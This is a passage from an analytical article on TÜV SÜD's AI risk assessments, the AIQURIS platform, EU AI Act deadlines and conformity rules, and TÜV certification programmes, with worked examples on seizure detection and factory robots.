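The assessors analysed about 60 risk characteristics for each use case and highlighted 21, based on how often each occurred and the highest risk level it reached. Performance and security had the largest shares of risk. The article singles out functional suitability (whether the system does the job it is meant to do), maintainability and confidentiality. Security risks were comparatively high because some systems processed sensitive data. Protective measures had reduced the highest remaining risks to an acceptable level, though the article does not define "acceptable".

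The review of the organisations covered 18 dimensions of maturity and found gaps in 12. Compliance, strategy and cybersecurity were strong, while oversight and process management were weaker. Companies tended to neglect plans for decommissioning, the last stage of the life cycle. A factory that retires an inspection model, for example, has to decide what will check the parts instead, who will delete the stored images, and whether other software still relies on the model's output.

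The companies' testing did not always cover risks specific to AI, such as adversarial attacks. Strong cybersecurity does not make up for this, because an attacker can attack an AI system with a sticker, without access to networks or accounts. The companies had several testing tools but did not always use them systematically.

Experts from the Forum's network recommended staff training, a closer link between business strategy and technical products, and a proper system for managing failures. They also advised companies to repeat the assessment regularly, which makes sense for models that drift.

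Five cases are too few to show how common any of these problems is. Even if the five were a random sample and none had a particular fault, up to 45% of such systems could still have it, at the 95% confidence level (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). The sample was probably not random, since the companies took part through a Forum initiative on AI in industry. The article also calls the organisations' maturity "well-managed" overall, despite gaps in two thirds of the dimensions. This is possible if most gaps were small or affected only one company, but the article gives no breakdown.

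Hauser's unit at TÜV SÜD sold the assessment. In the same month he became chief executive of a new venture that sold software for managing the same risks, so he had a commercial interest in the finding that manufacturers needed help. The article reports no follow-up, so readers cannot tell whether the companies closed the gaps or whether doing so prevented any failures.

### From AI Procured to AIQURIS

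The readiness assessment mainly serves organisations that already build or run an AI system, but buyers must judge someone else's system before signing a contract. TÜV SÜD launched AI Procured in Singapore on 25 January 2024 to sell these buyers a software platform by subscription. The Singapore Economic Development Board's *TÜV SÜD establishes AI Procured platform to qualify AI solutions* (2024) lists an assessment method, data testing and monitoring of systems in use among the planned services. TÜV SÜD and FutureLabs Ventures, a firm that sets up new companies with large corporations, provided €3.6 million to develop the first product, and both kept a stake.

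The venture had changed its name to AIQURIS (AI Quality and Risk) by 2 December 2024, when TÜV SÜD (2024) announced a seed funding round. TÜV SÜD led the round, and FutureLabs also invested. Hauser ran the company, with Martin Saerbeck, from the same TÜV SÜD unit, as chief technology officer. They had just finished a minimum viable product, a first version with enough functions for early customers, so the platform was still under development for most of 2024.

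AIQURIS's *AI Risk Management for Full AI Control* explains how the current platform works. The customer enters the business context of a use case, including its goals, users, data and the countries whose laws apply. The software produces a risk profile from more than 200 types of risk, sorted into the same six groups as TÜV SÜD's framework. It then turns the risks into requirements and links these to standards, laws such as the EU AI Act, industry rules and the customer's own policies. Finally, it produces an action plan that assigns steps to departments such as legal, procurement and engineering.

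TÜV SÜD's 2023 slides lacked a step for turning risks into requirements. AIQURIS's software performs this step, but AIQURIS does not publish the rules the software uses, so outsiders cannot check whether two similar systems would receive similar requirements.

The standards behind the method are clearer in a later two-day course, AIQURIS's *AI Quality and Risk Management Training Programme*, than in the 2023 slides. The course, which Saerbeck helped to develop, lists standards for the quality model, AI and data life cycles, data quality, risk management and management systems, but not the ISO/IEC documents on the robustness of neural networks or on transparency.

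### A hospital buys a seizure detector

Suppose a hospital wants to buy software that monitors patients' EEGs and raises an alarm when it detects an epileptic seizure. The questions and figures are illustrative. The hospital enters the purpose, the patients and staff involved, the type of data and the country. A profile across the six groups could then lead to questions like these.

| Group | Question for the vendor or the hospital |
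|---|---|
| Safety | Who or what will notice a seizure at night if the software misses it? |
| Security | Could an intruder in the hospital network alter the EEG signal or silence an alarm? |
| Legal | Does the product's approval as a medical device cover this use, including for children? |
| Ethics | Does the software detect seizures equally well in patients of different ages and with other brain conditions? |
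| Performance | What share of seizures does it detect, and how many false alarms does it raise per day? |
| Sustainability | Can it run on existing computers, or does it need a new server that runs day and night? |

The performance question has two parts because software with a high detection rate can still be useless. Suppose the hospital monitors ten patients for ten days, and they have 20 seizures in total. Software that detects 95% of them catches 19. If it also raises one false alarm every two hours for each patient, that makes 1,200 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 64 would be real, and nurses would soon stop rushing to respond.

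The hospital could therefore require a detection rate of at least 95% and no more than two false alarms per patient per day. With 200 false alarms instead of 1,200, about one alarm in 12 would be real. To check the first limit, the neurologists could test the software on recordings of seizures from patients whose data was not used to develop it. If it detects all 59 seizures from 59 different patients, the hospital can be 95% confident that the true detection rate is at least 95%, since 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. If it misses one, the test needs 93 seizures. The recordings also have to resemble those of the hospital's future patients.

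Under the action plan, procurement staff would write both limits into the contract, and the IT department would check the network connection. The vendor would have to announce every new version of the model so that the neurologists could repeat the test.

### The platform in use

AIQURIS leaves most technical testing to other firms. Its *Stronger AI assurance through expert testing partners* names AIDX, Vulcan and Tescom as testing partners and presents a joint project with AIDX as its main example. The system in that project was UltraScale, a platform companies use to search, summarise and translate their documents. The AI Verify Foundation, a Singapore organisation that promotes AI testing, published the case in May 2025.

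According to AI Verify Foundation's *Ultra mAinds x AIQURIS x AIDX* (2025), AIQURIS found high or critical risks in four of the six groups. Legal risks were the most serious. They included unclear accountability, breaches of contract and leaks of confidential data. In security, AIQURIS found ambiguous roles, poor audit trails and weaknesses that might let someone manipulate the output. It judged the safety and sustainability risks acceptable.

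AIDX then tested the accuracy of translations and the tendency to produce harmful content. For accuracy, it used 997 sentences and eight languages. One measure, BLEU, counts how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference version, so a correct translation that uses different words can score low. AIDX therefore added a measure of similarity in meaning, and people checked a sample. For harmful content, it sent about 160 prompts in each language. The computing cost about 520 Singapore dollars, but the partners waived the much less predictable cost of experts' time.

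The tests covered only a small part of the risk profile. They did not address accountability or contracts, which need organisational measures anyway. More surprisingly, AIDX's harmful-content test did not include prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text a model receives, although AIQURIS had warned of manipulated output. The manufacturing study had found the same kind of omission. The case study shows how the division of labour works, but it does not show how well UltraScale performed because it includes no test scores. AIDX deleted the data and results when the project ended.

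AIQURIS was still active in 2026, when AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* listed it as the tester of a career-guidance chatbot from NCS, a Singapore technology company. In *Assuring trustworthy AI*, NCS calls the assessment framework independent but also states that it developed the framework with AIQURIS. The result is therefore less independent than it would be if NCS had played no part in writing the criteria.

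In May 2026 Singapore also announced an accreditation programme for AI testers. The foundation names six organisations that have shown interest, including AIDX and Vulcan. AIQURIS is not among them, which fits its role of mostly specifying tests for others to run.

AIQURIS has moved well beyond procurement. *The Solution behind Responsible AI* describes advice, training and the platform for legal, risk, IT and management teams as well as buyers. The company still describes itself as a TÜV SÜD venture in *Where AI innovation meets trust and control*, and the head of FutureLabs sits on its advisory board. The most recent public statement on its investors, the funding announcement of December 2024, does not give the size of either stake. TÜV SÜD continued to sell AI training and assessments under its own name.

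## Test marks and certificates under the EU AI Act, 2025 and 2026

In 2025 TÜV SÜD added test marks and certificates that manufacturers can show to their customers, whereas a readiness assessment ends in a report that the client can keep private. The marks and certificates refer to the EU AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages, so their value depends on what the Act requires and when each requirement takes effect.

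### Risk classes and deadlines

The Act bans a few uses of AI outright. It permits high-risk systems but holds them to its strictest requirements. A system can be high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers sensitive uses in areas such as employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. It can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I. For chatbots and some other systems, the Act only requires transparency, such as telling people that they are dealing with a machine. It sets no specific requirements for simple games and most other software.

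Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them because the technical standards and the national systems for conformity assessment were late. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), by the law firm White & Case, and *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, give the new dates.

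| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties, including the disclosure of deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent; machine-readable marking by generative systems that were on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for systems that are high-risk because of their use (Annex III) |
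| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for systems that are high-risk because of product safety law (Annex I) |

According to SRD Rechtsanwälte, systems put on the market before the relevant high-risk requirements take effect generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A recruitment program launched in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years without meeting the requirements. Buyers who want outside evidence have to rely on voluntary assessments until the new dates, and after that for older systems.

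### When the law requires a notified body

When TÜV SÜD announced its AI Act certificate in November 2025, it overstated the need for notified bodies by writing that they must verify the conformity of AI products in higher risk classes. *Conformity assessment of high‑risk AI systems under the EU AI Act* (2026), from the German electrotechnical association VDE, explains that providers assess their own systems in seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including employment, education and law enforcement. In the eighth, biometrics, providers can also do so if they have applied the relevant harmonised standards (European standards recognised for showing compliance with the law) or common specifications. Otherwise a notified body has to examine the provider's quality management and technical documentation.

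AI in a regulated product goes through the same assessment procedure as the product. If a medical device needs assessment by a notified body, that body also checks the AI requirements.

A substantial modification requires a new assessment, unless the provider planned and documented the change in advance. This exception is very important for machine learning. For example, a provider that retrains its model every quarter can describe the method, tests and permitted limits in the original documentation. If it then switches to a different kind of camera the plan did not mention, it would probably need a new assessment.

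TÜV SÜD did not claim to be a notified body under the AI Act in its 2025 announcements. In November 2025 it said the designation procedures were still under way. The TÜV-Verband, the association that represents the TÜV companies politically, was still worried about delays in June 2026. Its *Akkreditierungs-Readiness als Voraussetzung für einen funktionierenden EU-Binnenmarkt* (2026) warns that qualified testing bodies may have to wait because their national accreditation body has no assessors or finished criteria for a new law, and names the AI Act as an example.

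According to White & Case, the July amendment allows certain notified bodies under product laws to assess high-risk AI for a transitional period while they await designation under the AI Act. TÜV SÜD could benefit because it has long been a notified body for medical devices. Manufacturers can check each body's designations and their scope in NANDO, the European Commission's public database, before planning a product launch that depends on one.

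TÜV SÜD (2025) also lists certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, among its services but does not mention accreditation. A company may issue such certificates without accreditation, but then no public authority has checked whether its auditors are competent to audit AI management. A customer should ask for the accreditation certificate and check that its scope includes this standard. Even an accredited certificate would not show that a product complies with the AI Act.

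### TÜV SÜD's tool, mark and certificate

| Offer | What it examines | What the customer receives | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act Risk Navigator | The user's own answers about an AI system or model | A provisional risk class and the requirements that go with it | None; it does not replace a legal evaluation |
| Test mark for low-risk AI | The product, under a test programme for its application | A test mark, with extra consumer information on request | None; the law requires no test for these systems |
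| Attestation of Conformity | Technical documentation and some or all of the Act's general technical requirements | A voluntary certificate | Does not replace the EU declaration of conformity or permit CE marking |

The Risk Navigator is a free online multiple-choice questionnaire with links to the legal text. TÜV AI.Lab, a joint venture of five TÜV companies, developed it, and TÜV SÜD has offered its own version since September 2025. The result depends on accurate answers, and the hardest questions require judgement, such as whether an AI function protects anyone's safety. Anyone who completed the questionnaire before July 2026 should repeat it, because the amendment changed the definition of a safety component and the treatment of machinery.

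TÜV SÜD (2025) introduced the test mark for low-risk AI on 14 July. It is for manufacturers and operators whose systems fall outside the Act's strict requirements. The test programmes cover energy efficiency, robustness, data processing and functional safety, and vary by application. The announcement gives no limits that a product must meet.

One of the first applications is AI that helps automatic sliding doors save energy. Such a door might learn to stay closed when people only walk past. A test that measured only heating costs could favour a door that opens late or not at all, because it loses little heat. The test would also have to count how often people have to wait, including people with wheelchairs or prams. As long as a conventional sensor stops the door from closing on someone, an error by the AI wastes energy or time but should not injure anybody.

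TÜV SÜD also connects the mark with voluntary commitments by manufacturers under "Article 69 of the AI Act". That number comes from the Commission's 2021 draft. In the final Act, Article 95 covers voluntary codes of conduct, and Article 69 covers member states' access to a pool of experts. The mistake does not affect the tests, but a manufacturer that copied the reference into its sales material would cite the wrong provision.

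The Attestation of Conformity is for manufacturers that want an early outside opinion. TÜV SÜD (2025) announced it on 25 November, warning that "deadlines are approaching". The Commission had proposed postponing those deadlines six days earlier. Assessors review the technical documentation that Article 11 of the Act requires for high-risk systems. For a recruitment program, they might check that the documentation includes the origin of the training data, error rates for different groups of applicants, and instructions for recruiters on overruling the system.

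The certificate can cover "some or all" of the general technical requirements. Two products with the same certificate may therefore have gone through very different examinations, so buyers need to see which requirements were covered. CE marking, the manufacturer's sign that a product meets all applicable EU rules, comes later and remains the manufacturer's responsibility.

The attestation is probably most useful where the Act does not require a notified body. The maker of the recruitment program may assess its own product, so TÜV SÜD's review could be the only independent one. A maker of AI for medical devices will usually need a notified body's assessment anyway, so the attestation serves more as preparation for that assessment.

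### Is a mobile robot low-risk?

The other example for the low-risk mark is a fleet of autonomous mobile robots that coordinate their routes inside a factory. TÜV SÜD states that such systems count as low-risk under the Act, but whether they do depends on what else the AI does.

"Low-risk" is a fair label if the AI only chooses routes and a laser scanner with conventional safety logic stops the robot when someone is in the way. The amended Act counts an AI system as having a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Systems that solely optimise performance or automate a task do not have a safety function. A bad route wastes time, but the scanner still stops the robot. Under ISO/IEC TR 5469, a report on AI and functional safety, the AI is at usage level D because it is outside the safety function and cannot affect it.

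If the manufacturer removes the scanner and uses a trained camera model to detect people and trigger the brakes, the AI's purpose is to prevent injury, which makes it a safety component at usage level A1. If the model fails to recognise a worker kneeling to pick up a screw, nothing else stops the robot.

The difficult cases lie in between. An AI system that controls speed to save time has no safety purpose, but SRD Rechtsanwälte note that it can still count as a safety component if its failure endangers people. For example, a robot might brake at 1 metre per second squared after a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, using a scanner with a range of 2 metres. At 1.5 metres per second, it needs about 1.6 metres to stop. At 2 metres per second, it needs 2.6 metres, so it would hit someone the scanner had detected correctly. A conventional controller that caps the speed at 1.5 metres per second would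 remove this danger and the main reason to treat the AI as a safety component.

A safety component's legal class also depends on whether the product must undergo a third-party assessment under its own product law because of risks to health or safety. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires such an assessment for safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. This clearly covers a camera model that keeps learning in the factory, but it is debatable whether it covers a model that the manufacturer has frozen after training.

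*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the July amendment moved machinery to a part of Annex I where only a few provisions of the AI Act apply directly. The Commission must instead write the high-risk requirements into the Machinery Regulation, including those on quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The new rules are to apply by 2 August 2028. A robot whose camera model qualifies as high-risk therefore stays in that class, but most of its manufacturer's duties will be in machinery law.

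The low-risk label therefore applies to a particular AI function and cannot be assumed to cover the whole robot. TÜV SÜD's announcement describes only route coordination, for which the label is right, but it also lists functional safety among the test criteria. A factory manager who sees the mark should ask which functions the assessors tested and whether AI is involved in stopping the robot.

### The joint programme of the TÜV companies

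TÜV SÜD founded TÜV AI.Lab in October 2023 with TÜV Rheinland, TÜV NORD, TÜV Hessen and TÜV Thüringen. The lab's task is to turn legal requirements into measurable criteria and test methods, which TÜV SÜD's published AI Quality Framework largely lacks. It has since developed a joint certification programme for the TÜV companies.

In September 2026, TÜV-Verband announced in *TÜV-Organisationen entwickeln Zertifizierung für vertrauenswürdige KI* that certification would be available from the end of the year. The association presented the programme in Berlin on 26 November, and regular operation was due to begin in 2027. TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb* lists three pilot partners: the software company Phnx Alpha, the police of Baden-Württemberg and CoPilot Pflege ("Pflege" means nursing care).

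Customers can choose between three certifications, which Hesse (2026), in *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm*, describes.

| Certification | What assessors examine | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI Core Check | Basic quality and safety requirements for systems outside the high-risk class | Proof that the system meets the basic requirements; Hesse does not describe its form |
| AI Risk Coverage | The risks of a specific use and how the provider limits them | Documents and on-site inspections |
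| AI Assurance | The same, plus selected properties of the system | Documents, on-site inspections and technical tests, for example with unexpected inputs |

For example, if a chatbot advises families on nursing care, assessors for AI Risk Coverage could read the provider's analysis of what happens when the chatbot gives wrong advice about benefits, then visit the provider to check whether staff review complaints. For AI Assurance, they would also ask the chatbot questions, including some with spelling mistakes, in dialect or with missing information, and count the wrong answers.

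AI Assurance provides the evidence closest to what a safety engineer would want. But assessors test only "selected" properties, so a certificate based on robustness tests would reveal little about, say, discrimination. The certificate needs to name the tested properties, the conditions and the model version. *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*, an article in the magazine *manage it*, reports that the amount of evidence depends on the use and its risks, which is sensible but makes certificates harder to compare.

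The association called the pilot phase a success. Hesse adds that its lessons will still go into the final test criteria, so the companies launched the programme before its criteria were final. He reports no results from the pilots. The police results would be especially interesting, because some police uses of AI are high-risk under Annex III while others, such as transcribing dictated notes, may not be.

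AI Core Check largely overlaps with TÜV SÜD's own low-risk mark. If both stay on the market, customers could see two different TÜV marks on similar products.

The association supported the launch with its *TÜV KI-Studie 2026*, for which the polling institute forsa surveyed 1,009 people aged 16 and over in Germany. Hesse describes the survey as representative. Of the respondents, 90% saw risks in AI that nobody can currently assess, and 73% considered voluntary certification and quality seals from independent bodies important. For safety checks, 55% put most trust in independent testing organisations and 6% in the manufacturers.

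For a simple random sample of this size, the margin of error is about three percentage points, so chance does not explain the large gap between testers and manufacturers. The sponsor's interest is a bigger concern, because the association's members sell the certificates the respondents were asked about. People can also approve of a seal in a survey without knowing what the assessors tested or paying more for a product that carries it.

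### The client pays the certifier

The respondents trusted independent testers, yet these testers depend on repeat business from the companies they assess. Besides the attestation, TÜV SÜD sells training and gap assessments, which show a manufacturer where its product falls short of the Act. The same staff could therefore help prepare a product and later assess it.

Accreditation exists partly to control such conflicts. Under ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products, a certifier may not act as a consultant on a product it certifies. Article 31 of the AI Act similarly bars notified bodies from helping to design or develop the systems they assess, and from consultancy that would compromise their independence. General training is usually acceptable, but a gap assessment is harder to classify. Assessors may point out that error rates for older applicants are missing, but they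 become consultants if they design the study to measure those rates.

These rules are a good answer for accredited certificates and the work of notified bodies. TÜV SÜD's announcements of the low-risk mark and the attestation do not mention accreditation, so a buyer cannot assume that an outside authority supervises either. TÜV SÜD could strengthen both by publishing the test criteria and stating whether it had also sold the manufacturer services to prepare for the assessment.

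The EU allows only one accreditation body per country, which keeps these bodies from competing for customers. In its June 2026 paper, the TÜV-Verband asks that testing companies automatically have the right to use another member state's body when their own cannot yet offer the service. It insists that the full assessment would remain. The proposal would shorten delays, but it would also give testing companies some choice over who supervises them, and the EU would have to make sure that they used it only to save time.

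None of these rules changes who pays. The hardest case for TÜV SÜD is still the collapse of the Brumadinho dam, which its subsidiary had declared stable. In January 2020, Brazilian prosecutors charged 16 people with homicide, five from TÜV SÜD and 11 from the mine's owner, Vale, and charged both companies with environmental crimes. A federal court accepted charges in January 2023. TÜV SÜD has denied legal responsibility for the collapse and said the stability declarations complied with the rules.
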